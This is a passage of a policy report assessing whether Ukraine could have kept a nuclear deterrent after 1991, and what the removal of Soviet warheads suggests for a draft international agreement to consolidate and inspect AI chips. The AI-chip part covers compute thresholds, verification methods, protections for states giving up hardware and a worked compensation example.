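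The missiles were also aimed at the United States, and Ukraine had no targeting data for Russia. Even with new data, the missiles could most likely have reached Siberia and the Russian Far East but not Moscow. Intercontinental missiles have a minimum range because they are built to cross an ocean, and the two missile bases, at Pervomaisk and Khmelnytskyi, are only about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow.

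Only Russia could service the warheads, and that dependence worried Kravchuk. By Kataev's figures for their age and permitted life, they would have reached their limit between 1998 and 2001 at the latest. They would have been at least 13 years past it when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and more than 20 years past it when Russia invaded in 2022.

Such limits are cautious, and a warhead doesn't stop working on a fixed date. But the laboratories that had designed the warheads and the plants that could rebuild them were all in Russia. Ukraine had no site to test old or new warheads. It also had no early-warning system of its own, though Russia was so close that even a good system would have given it only minutes of warning.

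### What Ukraine had to work with

Budjeryn nevertheless describes what Kazakhstan and especially Ukraine inherited as "a generous starter package for any aspiring proliferator". The table lists Ukraine's main assets and what limited the use of each.

| Asset | Use to an independent force | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yuzhmash and its design bureau, Dnipropetrovsk | Had built SS-18 and SS-24 missiles | Did not make warheads |
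| Khartron, Kharkiv | Designed guidance and targeting systems | Needed Russian consent to change the command system |
| Research institutes in Kharkiv and Kyiv | Trained nuclear scientists | Had no warhead production to draw on |
| Uranium mines and research reactors | Raw material and expertise | No enrichment or reprocessing plants |
| Four central warhead stores | Guards under Ukrainian oath by mid-1993 | Warheads still locked |
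| Missile troops | Many units under Ukrainian oath | Top commanders kept the Soviet oath until early 1994 |
| 44 heavy bombers and at least 588 cruise missiles | Better suited than the silo missiles to targets in western Russia | Vulnerable on their airfields |
| Over 2,000 tactical weapons | Short range, and weak locks on some older types | All gone by May 1992 |

Some Ukrainian scientists had kept their security clearances and their knowledge from Soviet times. Viktor Bar'yakhtar of the Academy of Sciences told Budjeryn that they had precise data on how much nuclear material each type of warhead contained. The data helped them work out the exchange of warheads for reactor fuel, so Ukraine depended less on Russian figures than the secrecy around warheads would suggest.

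Russia also needed Ukraine's help to maintain some of its missiles. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer of the Dnipropetrovsk missile bureau, told the Defence Council that Yuzhmash serviced missiles deployed in Russia, particularly the SS-18s. He thought Ukraine could trade this work for Russian maintenance of Ukraine's warheads. The trade might have kept the weapons safe for some years, but it would have been a poor basis for deterring Russia, because Moscow could have stopped servicing the warheads in a crisis.

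The tactical weapons were the most useful against Russia, and they left Ukraine before anyone in Kyiv had seriously discussed a deterrent. At least half of them were in Russia when the Defence Council met on 2 April 1992. Even then, the participants talked mostly about how to disarm safely and on what terms.

### How long it would have taken, and at what price

Locks on nuclear weapons are designed to stop a thief or a rogue crew with hours or days to break them, but Ukraine had engineers who could work on them for years. Colonel General Yevgeniy Maslin, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, reportedly said in 1993 that Russia had in effect lost control of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. According to some estimates from late that year, Ukraine would break the codes between December 1993 and March 1994.

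Breaking the codes would not have given Ukraine a usable force. In *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, Budjeryn (2016) objects that the popular story of a country surrendering the world's third-largest arsenal leaves out important facts. She estimates that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control. It would then have had to replace the warheads as they aged, and it had no weapons programme to do so.

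The low end of Kuchma's estimate to the Rada of the cost of producing nuclear weapons comes to $16 billion a year, sixteen times the estimated value of all the fuel Ukraine was to receive for its strategic warheads. Kuchma was asking deputies to approve the NPT, so he had reason to choose a high number. But even a tenth of that would have been a heavy burden for a government that could not afford housing for its retiring officers.

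Volodymyr Tolubko, the former missile commander, argued in 1992 that a nuclear deterrent would cost less than modernising a large conventional army. He could have been right about the first few years, when Ukraine would have relied on Soviet warheads, but making its own later would have been expensive. Horbulin, Kuchma's security adviser, recalled that Ukraine lacked the money and time to turn an arsenal dependent on Russia into one that served Ukrainian purposes.

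### Mearsheimer's case for a Ukrainian deterrent

The best-known argument for keeping the weapons is John Mearsheimer's *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), published in *Foreign Affairs*. Mearsheimer, an American political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote that Washington should have quietly encouraged Ukraine to build a deterrent as soon as it became independent. He wanted Europe's great powers, among which he counted Germany and Ukraine, to have secure arsenals and the smaller countries to have none.

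He began from the likelihood of conflict. Russia and Ukraine shared a long, unprotected border and a violent history. They were already quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and about 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) traces Ukrainian leaders' second thoughts about disarmament to the coup of August 1991, when the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv. He told Ukraine's leaders to obey the new regime or the army would move in.

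Mearsheimer then ruled out the alternatives to nuclear weapons. Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine, measured by population, output and industry, so a Ukrainian army would fight hard but eventually lose. No Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, and extending NATO's protection so far east would enrage Russia. But if Ukraine had nuclear weapons, it might use them when facing defeat, and Russia could not dismiss that possibility.

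He also calculated that Ukraine's force could survive a surprise attack. If Russia destroyed every bomber and 90 per cent of the 176 missiles, Ukraine would still have 13 SS-19s and 5 SS-24s, with 128 warheads between them (13 × 6 plus 5 × 10). If only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. He chose 90 per cent to be pessimistic, since a comparable worst-case study of a Soviet attack on American missiles had estimated losses of 79 per cent.

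The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a force that Ukraine did not have, one able to launch its surviving missiles and aim them at Russian cities. Mearsheimer himself reported that Ukraine supposedly could not launch them. Ukrainian commanders would also have had to survive and give the order. He proposed that leaders delegate launch authority in advance, which would have made an unauthorised launch more likely.

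Mearsheimer also predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever other countries did, and that American pressure would therefore only do harm. He was wrong within months. Sinovets and Budjeryn attribute the error to how American theorists think about nuclear weapons. They searched Ukrainian records and found that "deterrence thinking was conspicuously lacking", though many documents are still classified. The failed prediction removes one of the two reasons for his advice, that a nuclear Ukraine was inevitable, but it doesn't refute the advice itself.

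### Miller's reply and the objections to a nuclear Ukraine

Steven Miller of Harvard replied in the same issue with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (Miller 1993). He identified two central claims in the pro-nuclear case, that the weapons would stabilise the region and that they would give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee of its security. He granted that neither claim was easy to dismiss and that together they looked convincing at first glance.

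Mearsheimer listed four possible objections to these claims in order to answer them. The first was that a Ukrainian arsenal would wreck the NPT and the START treaties and encourage other states to seek nuclear weapons. The second was that Ukraine might lack the technical means or the political stability to be trusted with one. The third was that Russia would react violently. The fourth was that even a small chance of nuclear war was worse than a larger chance of a conventional one.

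Mearsheimer accepted that the NPT might be weakened, but thought the damage would be limited if Washington treated Ukraine as an heir to the Soviet arsenal instead of a new nuclear state. He also considered preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine more important than protecting the treaty. He argued that states seek nuclear weapons more out of fear than in imitation of other states, and that a Russian reconquest of Ukraine would frighten Poland and Germany more than Ukrainian missiles would.

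He was less persuasive on stability. He named four nuclear states that had gone through domestic turmoil without their nuclear weapons becoming part of the struggle, including the Soviet Union in 1991. But during the August coup that year, the chief of the General Staff may have had access to all three nuclear briefcases. The weapons played no part in the outcome, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the system was safe.

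He was most candid about nuclear war, calling deterrence a "Faustian bargain" that was attractive only because the alternative was a reasonable chance of a destructive conventional war. Anyone who thought such a war with Russia unlikely in 1993 had good reason to reject the bargain, because Ukrainian weapons would then have created a risk for little benefit. The two sides probably disagreed most deeply about how likely that war was.

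Deputies in Kyiv clearly preferred Mearsheimer's article to Miller's. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that an organisation gave the Rada Ukrainian translations of both, and that the next day deputies asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

### The dangerous period before the weapons worked

Ukraine would have needed at least some months to become able to fire the weapons. It would have been trying openly, so Russia would have had a strong reason to act before it succeeded. Mearsheimer agreed that Russian leaders would consider a preventive war but thought they would decide against it. He argued that a conventional attack would meet a large Ukrainian army and a nuclear one would spread fallout over Russia. Most importantly, Moscow could not rule out Ukraine managing to fire a few weapons back.

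Russia knew these weapons better than an attacker normally knows its target, which weakens that last point. Soviet engineers had designed the locks, Russian specialists helped service the warheads, and the army knew the position of every silo. But Maslin's remark suggests that even he, the general responsible for the warheads, was unsure how much control Moscow still had. Such doubts might have made Russia's leaders hesitate to attack, but Ukraine would have risked its existence by relying on them.

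Russia might also have taken weapons back without a war. In February 1992, six Su-24M bombers flew from the Starokostiantyniv airbase in Ukraine to Russia and never returned. Many officers in the nuclear forces had divided loyalties, and if Ukraine had openly tried to get the codes, they would have had to choose a side.

Ukraine and Russia could have ended up in a confrontation that neither government wanted. In January 1993 Ivan Selin, the chairman of the American nuclear regulator, wrote to the defence secretary describing how "understandable and innocent events" could lead to one. In the letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he imagined Ukraine holding out for compensation and Russia delaying in response. Russian politicians would then speak up for ethnic Russians in Crimea, and alarmed Ukrainians would "start believing their own public positions".

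Ukraine would probably have faced this in isolation, without the Western loans it needed. Mearsheimer saw the same danger but blamed American policy. He thought a quarrel between Washington and Kyiv might persuade Moscow that it could attack without much damage to its relations with the West, and noted that the United States had tolerated Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear facility. His plan therefore needed Washington to change its policy, which it showed little sign of doing.

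Keeping the weapons with Russian consent, as Tolubko proposed, would have been safer, but Moscow would probably have demanded a military union in return. Ukraine might then have kept the missiles but lost much of the independence they were supposed to protect.

### What 2014 and 2022 prove

Mearsheimer was right about the danger to Ukraine. Russia did attack, seizing Crimea first, and no Western state had given Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee. He was too pessimistic about the Ukrainian army, which was still fighting more than four years after the 2022 invasion. But the army has relied heavily on Western weapons, which an isolated, nuclear-armed Ukraine might not have received.

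A working deterrent seems more likely to have prevented the 2022 invasion than the seizure of Crimea in 2014. In 2022 Russia sent an army towards Kyiv and threatened Ukraine's existence as a state, and a nuclear threat is most believable when a state's survival is at stake. In 2014 Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea within days. A Ukrainian threat to destroy Russian cities over a peninsula would have been hard to believe when Russia could destroy Ukraine in return. Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack, and Russia's didn't stop Ukraine from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

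Ukrainian public support for nuclear weapons has grown considerably since the 1990s. Support for restoring nuclear status reached 49.3 per cent in the second half of 2014, according to a survey that Sinovets and Budjeryn cite, compared with a previous high of 33 per cent in 1994. In December 2024 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found 73 per cent in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons. Support fell to 46 per cent when the question included sanctions and the loss of Western support, the consequences that Ukraine's government had expected in the 1990s if it kept the weapons.

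Bill Clinton said in April 2023 that he regretted pressing Ukraine to give up its weapons. In October 2024, Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would have to seek nuclear weapons again if it could not join NATO. The following month, however, his foreign ministry said the country remained committed to the NPT. These statements are strong evidence that the assurances of 1994 failed. They are much weaker evidence about whether Ukraine had a deterrent to give up, because the deal could have been bad and still better than the available alternatives.

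Andreas Umland, an analyst at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, makes a more careful argument that disarmament was a mistake. He says that NPT members cannot rely on security assurances, and that Russia could invade only because its nuclear weapons protected it from outside intervention. The war supports both points. But for his argument to apply to Ukraine in 1994, the country would also have had to survive the transition and keep a usable force until 2022, long after the inherited warheads had passed their permitted life.

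Budjeryn and Pifer consider keeping the weapons unrealistic, based on the conditions of the early 1990s. Their case is strong for the first few years, when Ukraine had no codes for the weapons, little money and no foreign backing, but weaker over two or three decades. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons with less industry than Ukraine had, so a determined Ukrainian government could probably have done so too. But it would have had to accept poverty, isolation and the risk that Russia would strike first, for a purpose that hardly any Ukrainian politician supported at the time.

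The evidence therefore favours Budjeryn and Pifer on what Ukraine could realistically have done in 1994. But Mearsheimer was probably right that Russia would not have marched on Kyiv if Ukraine had somehow built a secure arsenal by 2022.

### What Ukraine might have obtained instead

Ukraine did not have to accept exactly the terms it got when it gave up the weapons. One proposal was to keep a token force. According to RFE/RL, the former Georgian foreign minister Tedo Japaridze claims he overheard his president, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggest to Kravchuk over dinner in April 1993 that Ukraine keep a single working missile "to ward off any madman". Ukraine would then have had the political disadvantages of being a nuclear state with almost none of the protection, because it would still have needed the codes and Russia would have had only one silo to destroy.

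Ukraine probably could not have obtained a firm guarantee, and even Mearsheimer thought an American promise to defend it unwise. Ukrainian negotiators might have done better with a commitment between a guarantee and an assurance. For example, the Budapest Memorandum could have set a deadline for consultations, or listed the weapons Ukraine would receive and the sanctions an attacker would face. Such terms would have required much less of the US Senate than a commitment to fight, though Russia would have had little reason to sign them.

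Ukraine could also have taken longer to give up the warheads. START I would have allowed it until December 2001, but Kravchuk privately promised to send the last ones by June 1996. With another five and a half years, Ukraine would have kept some leverage while Russia was demanding payment for gas and disputing Crimea. The warheads were ageing, though, and waiting would also have delayed the reactor fuel. Even the slowest schedule START I allowed would have ended more than 12 years before Russia moved into Crimea.

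Ukraine could, at least in principle, have received more money. The United States reportedly gave Kazakhstan cash and aid worth $100 million for the uranium in Project Sapphire, or about $172,000 per kilogram. If Ukraine's 1,900 strategic warheads each contained 16 to 25 kilograms of uranium, they would have been worth between $5 billion and $8 billion at that rate, compared with the $1 billion Ukraine was promised. This is an upper limit, because Washington could afford to be generous over half a tonne of uranium but not over 30 tonnes or more. Still, the comparison suggests that Ukraine could have argued for payment based on what disarmament was worth to American security, and not only on the price of reactor fuel.

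The most useful concession would probably have been conventional arms. In 1992, Konyukhov had proposed that Ukraine gradually replace its SS-24s with precise non-nuclear missiles, which his bureau could develop. Ukraine also had the bombers and the cruise missiles, and the NPT did not forbid fitting those missiles with conventional warheads. START I counted the bombers as nuclear carriers, so Washington and Moscow would have had to agree to their conversion. Ukraine would also have needed money to maintain the bombers, and such large aircraft might not have survived the first days of a war with Russia.

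The cruise missiles were a better prospect, since they were easier to store and hide. A few hundred of them with conventional warheads would have let Ukraine strike airfields and depots far behind the front, though they would not have deterred Russia as a nuclear arsenal might have. Ukraine gave nearly all of them to Russia in 1999 to settle part of its gas debt.

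## What the case suggests for consolidating AI chips

No government has yet given up AI chips as Ukraine gave up its warheads, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, have drafted a treaty that would put most of the world's chips under international inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop developers from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

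No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not exist. They also admit that under an agreement, governments would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Article V of their draft, on "chip consolidation", is the part that most resembles the gathering of Soviet warheads.

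### What Article V would require

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the largest AI models. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Article V covers any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, whether they are in the same building or linked by a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

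Each government would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and place them in facilities it has declared to an international technical body. By then it would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and it would update the register every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which the technical body would have to approve and inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.

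Consolidation in this sense involves much less movement than it did in the Soviet case. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Consolidation would normally happen inside each country. Under Article XV, however, a state that left the agreement would have to disable its clusters permanently or send them somewhere approved by the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, placing important AI infrastructure in third countries from the start. The Soviet case is most relevant to such cross-border transfers.

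### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require inspectors' approval for those above 10^22. The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from these thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 in realistic use performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week, but reaching the higher one would take about two years, which is impractical.

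Owners could get around the limit by combining clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 73 days if they worked together without losing speed. The draft therefore forbids owners from splitting up clusters or rotating chips between sites to evade monitoring. It also restricts research into training methods that would let scattered chips work together.

The limit is also a compromise, because smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult. They would consider lowering the limit to eight chips, but this would make the search even harder.

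The proposal also includes a staged version that starts with the largest sites. Governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would follow over the next two years, well after Article V's deadline of 120 days. Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could be used to break the rules fastest. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in under three hours. However, a slower schedule gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

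The Soviet army's final withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, from January to early May 1992, took about as long as the 120 days Article V allows. But the army already guarded those weapons and knew where they were, whereas most governments would have to spend part of that time searching for chips.

### The precedents that the draft cites

Scher and colleagues follow each article with a note on precedents. The note on Article V cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose members listed their large warships, and START I, under which the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. It also cites the 97 production plants that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors.

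The note does not mention the removal of Soviet warheads to Russia. The Nunn–Lugar programme appears only in a footnote to Article IX, because a centre that employed former Soviet weapons scientists grew out of it. The omission is understandable, since Article V mostly leaves chips in the country where they already are. But none of the treaties in the note required one state to hand working hardware to another, so they offer little guidance on making such a handover fair.

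Applying the Soviet case to chips is therefore this report's inference, not one made by Scher and colleagues. The same is true of the judgements in the last column of the table and the three lessons about payment, verification and the protection of states that give up hardware.

### How chips differ from warheads

| Feature | Soviet warheads outside Russia | AI chips | Effect on consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
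| Number | About 6,250 in the three republics in January 1992 | Far more: by one estimate, 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s in China alone | Harder |
| Owner | Disputed between governments | Mostly private companies | Harder, with many owners to compensate, though ownership is clearer |
| Previous custodian and register | One military directorate, with serial numbers | No single custodian; sales records at many firms | Harder |
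| Value in ordinary use | None, until diluted into reactor fuel | High, and lost on every day out of use | Harder, unless owners keep remote access |
| Usable by whoever holds them | No, without codes from Moscow | Yes, with electricity and software | Harder |
| Ageing | Permitted life of 12 years, with Russian servicing | Useful life of a few years | Easier, because hidden chips lose value |
| Replacement | Only Russia could build new ones | On sale, but from very few manufacturers | Easier if inspectors monitor production, harder if not |
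| Hiding | Small enough for a truck | Large clusters use a lot of power, small ones do not | Easier for large clusters, harder for small ones |

The most important difference is probably that Ukraine could not fire its missiles, whereas a company or government with AI chips can use them immediately. Most of Ukraine's leaders therefore treated the missiles as something to trade. A chip owner would lose a working capability by giving up its chips, so it would have reason to demand more in return or refuse.

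AI chips also have no single custodian. Nobody has a register of them comparable to the 12th Main Directorate's register of warheads, so governments would have to build one from mandatory reports, sales records, interviews and inspections.

The best argument for consolidating AI chips is that they would be hard to replace in secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use nuclear good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If inspectors watched those few companies, a state that gave up its chips could not easily buy or build new ones without being noticed. This advantage would shrink if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

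Electricity use would help inspectors find large sites but not small ones. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images can often show the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply without attracting attention.

### Agreeing on terms first and paying by instalment

Ukraine won compensation for its tactical warheads only after it had shipped them to Russia, but it agreed on terms for its strategic warheads before shipping them, and exchanged them for reactor fuel in stages. A state giving up chips should likewise agree on the compensation, schedule and conditions before the first shipment, and receive the compensation as the chips leave.

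The draft agreement suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity in monitored data centres, but these payments would go to private owners. Its main incentive for states is that only members could own or make AI chips. Belfield also uses access to chips as an incentive, proposing that countries should be able to import the most advanced ones only if they comply with international safeguards on AI.

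Access to future chips is a strong incentive because chips last only a few years and most countries cannot make their own. But threatening to withhold them mainly punishes a state for staying out of the agreement and doesn't compensate it for the chips it has already bought. Ukraine faced a similar threat of isolation and still did not approve the NPT until it had also secured payment.

A state that gives up its chips would be better protected if it were compensated in cash or equipment rather than computing time. Once Russia had delivered reactor fuel, Ukraine could use it when it liked. Computing time can't be stored, and the state that received the chips could end the service at any moment.

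The most serious objection to bargaining first is that it is slow. The Trilateral Statement came a year after serious talks about the strategic warheads had begun, and the delay was tolerable because Moscow had the launch codes. Chips have no comparable lock, so if a government withheld 10,000 of them while it negotiated, their owner could complete a banned training run in a little over a day.

Inspectors could reduce this danger by monitoring chips where they are while governments negotiate over moving them. Ukraine and Russia did something similar when crews took the warheads off the SS-24 missiles before trains had carried all the warheads away. Monitoring would start at once, and payment would depend on moving the chips. This would not solve the problem if a state refused to admit inspectors until a price was agreed, just as Ukraine withheld ratification of START I.

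### Counting the chips and following their use

Outsiders never had a full inventory of the Soviet warheads, so they could not check what became of them. With chips, it would be better to agree on an inventory before any are moved, and then to check departures, arrivals and later use.

The draft agreement would do most of this. START I stopped applying to a warhead once it came off its missile, but the draft would cover a chip until its destruction was certified. Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

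A chip register would be weaker, because each country would compile its own. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. A country that had a million chips and declared 99 per cent of them could hide the other 10,000, enough to complete a banned training run in a little over a day.

There is a case for moving chips before the inventory is complete. The Soviet army moved its tactical weapons quickly without showing anyone a list, and apparently lost none. An inventory of chips would never be complete anyway, because smugglers and small firms will not report everything. The sensible compromise is to record serial numbers at the largest sites first and list the chips in every shipment before it leaves, while the search for smaller clusters continues.

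Research on AI verification has developed quickly but is still mostly theoretical. For locating and monitoring chips, Scher and colleagues cite three reports, including *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Ben Harack and others, from the Oxford Martin School. The most detailed on methods is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that had not been formally peer reviewed. They interviewed 18 experts and divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared use of chips follows the rules, and they must rule out undeclared use, including in hidden data centres.

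Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of doing this:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they have been doing.
- Devices on the network could intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use and show whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
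- Inspectors could interview the people who build and run data centres.
- Intelligence agencies could search for hidden sites.

The methods that rely on people are available now, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Some of the devices also have the same problem as the information barriers for warheads, since either side could have tampered with them. For chips, the secrets at risk are AI models, data and code instead of weapon designs.

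It is easier to verify where a chip is than whether it is being used for something dangerous. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, but no comparable method can detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Inspectors can count chips, much as they once counted missiles, and measure the chips' electricity use, but they have no agreed test for a dangerous model. This is one reason the draft limits the number of operations.

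Better verification equipment will not be enough if governments do not want to use it. The Trilateral Initiative on warhead material was never implemented, even though its equipment worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes committed support from the main decision-makers, which is reasonable for a technical survey but leaves out the hardest part, securing that support.

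### Protecting states that send hardware away

Gathering the warheads made Russia stronger and left Ukraine with nothing to withhold if Russia broke its promises. A state that receives other countries' chips would also gain power over those countries, so they would need enforceable promises, a neutral site for the hardware, or some continuing control over it.

The draft agreement has the same enforcement weakness as the Budapest Memorandum. Its Executive Council must unanimously approve any challenge inspection (an inspection of a suspected secret site), so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, just as Russia could veto action in the Security Council. Other members could propose amendments, but the council could adopt changes without their consent. A middle power might send its chips abroad under one set of terms and later be bound by another.

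A neutral site would at least keep the hardware away from a rival. Kazakhstan's sale of uranium to the United States in Project Sapphire showed that a third country can take dangerous material when the owner controls it and nobody else claims it. Chips meet the condition of owner control more easily than warheads did. But a neutral host would need enough electricity and data-centre space, and would have to resist pressure from larger states to seize the chips or cut off access.

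A state that sends its chips abroad could keep some control over them through a technical lock, similar to the key that the three republics asked for in 1991 but did not get. Scher and colleagues describe a licensing system in which chips would stop working unless several parties regularly approved their use. They intend it to discourage states from leaving the agreement, but it could also let the sending state shut down its chips if the receiving state broke its promises.

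Washington and Beijing would have good reasons to resist such a lock. A government could use it for blackmail in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker could disable thousands of chips at once. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring approval from several parties before anyone uses it. Shared approval would make misuse less likely, but it would also stop a small state from acting alone against a large one.

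The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, failed partly because of similar suspicions. According to a study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The study concludes from this that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

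The simplest protection is to leave the chips at home under inspection, as Article V generally would. Ukraine did not have that choice with its warheads, because the United States and Russia wanted only one nuclear successor state. But a government that keeps its chips could expel the inspectors and quickly start a banned training run. Sending the chips abroad reduces this risk but leaves the sender dependent on the host.

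Moving chips might also become unnecessary if they can be monitored remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the security features for this could take two to five years to develop. If that is right, a government should hesitate to send its hardware away permanently, since the reason for moving it may disappear within a few years.

### An invented example with 20,000 chips

In a hypothetical deal, a middle power agrees to send 20,000 H100-equivalents abroad in four shipments of 5,000. At $30,000 per chip, rounded from the 2025 price, each shipment is worth $150 million.

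For each shipment, the receiving state owes the sender $75 million in cash within 30 days of arrival. It also owes remote use of half the chips for the rest of their working lives, which the two sides value at another $75 million. The sender ships the next batch only after the cash arrives. Inspectors from a third country check the serial numbers at both ends. The table shows the position when each shipment arrives, before the receiving state has paid for it. For simplicity, it ignores ageing and any computing the sender has already done on the delivered chips.

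| Shipment | Sender still holds and owes | Receiving state holds | Receiving state now owes | What each side can verify | Sender's loss if the receiving state defaults now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15,000 chips ($450 million) | 5,000 chips | $75 million and use of 2,500 chips | Sender: arrivals, and its own work on 2,500 chips. Receiving state: 15,000 chips still at registered sites | $150 million |
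| Second | 10,000 chips ($300 million) | 10,000 chips | $75 million and use of 5,000 chips | Sender: arrivals, and its own work on 5,000 chips. Receiving state: 10,000 chips still at registered sites | $225 million |
| Third | 5,000 chips ($150 million) | 15,000 chips | $75 million and use of 7,500 chips | Sender: arrivals, and its own work on 7,500 chips. Receiving state: 5,000 chips still at registered sites | $300 million |
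| Fourth | None | 20,000 chips | $75 million and use of 10,000 chips | Sender: arrivals, and its own work on 10,000 chips. Receiving state: no chips left at registered sites, but not that none are hidden | $375 million |

Throughout, the sender needs the inspectors to tell it what the receiving state is doing with the other half of the chips.

If the receiving state defaults after the third shipment, it keeps the $75 million, cuts off the sender's access to 7,500 chips and expels the inspectors. By then the sender has delivered chips worth $450 million and received $150 million in cash, so it has lost $300 million. It can cancel the last shipment, but those 5,000 chips are worth only $150 million. It has the serial numbers of the chips it lost but can no longer find out what the receiving state is doing with them.

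If the receiving state had promised to pay entirely in cash, the loss at this point would have been $150 million, equal to the value of the chips still at home. The extra loss comes from the promise of future access, which leaves the sender more exposed with every shipment. The security assurances Ukraine received had the same weakness.

Withholding the last shipment would deter the receiving state from defaulting only if those chips were worth more to it than their market price. Washington and Moscow badly wanted Ukraine's last warheads, but a government that wanted only more computing power could take the 15,000 chips, default, and buy the rest elsewhere.

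The sender could also stop after receiving its third cash payment. The receiving state would lose less, since it would keep 15,000 chips and owe access to only half of them. Other countries would still have reason to worry, because the sender's remaining 5,000 chips could complete a banned training run in just over two days.

To protect the sender, the receiving state could deposit money with a third country. Once the receiving state had paid all the cash, a deposit of $300 million would cover the sender's access to 10,000 chips, and it could shrink as the chips aged. Alternatively, the last two shipments could go to a neutral host. The two governments would have to set up either arrangement before the first shipment, while the sender still had all 20,000 chips to bargain with.

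### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it is advancing quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its dangers. She replies that even a loose comparison can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail and make ambitious policies easier to discuss.

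The removal of Soviet warheads to Russia is not among the nuclear cases Hatz discusses. It is more useful as a warning about what happens to states that give up hardware than as a model to copy. It is a single case, and its outcome depended on the Soviet collapse, the state of Ukraine's economy and the people in office.

Other scholars have more confidence in nuclear precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT, with its inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest models for enforceable rules on AI. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and the speed of AI progress leaves less time. Both papers can be right, because an AI regime based on these treaties may still take too long to build.

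Unlike the warheads that left Ukraine, a trained AI model can be copied. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can remain on other computers after its developer gives up the chips that produced it. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many had published the weights. Collecting chips could limit further training but would not recover those models.

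Better training methods would also weaken a limit based on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do what 432 could do at the start (16 × 3 × 3 × 3). To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it to less than one chip.

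The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The research restrictions are its most intrusive part, and the Soviet withdrawal offers no guidance on them, because researchers in Ukraine were not reducing the uranium needed for a warhead by two-thirds each year.

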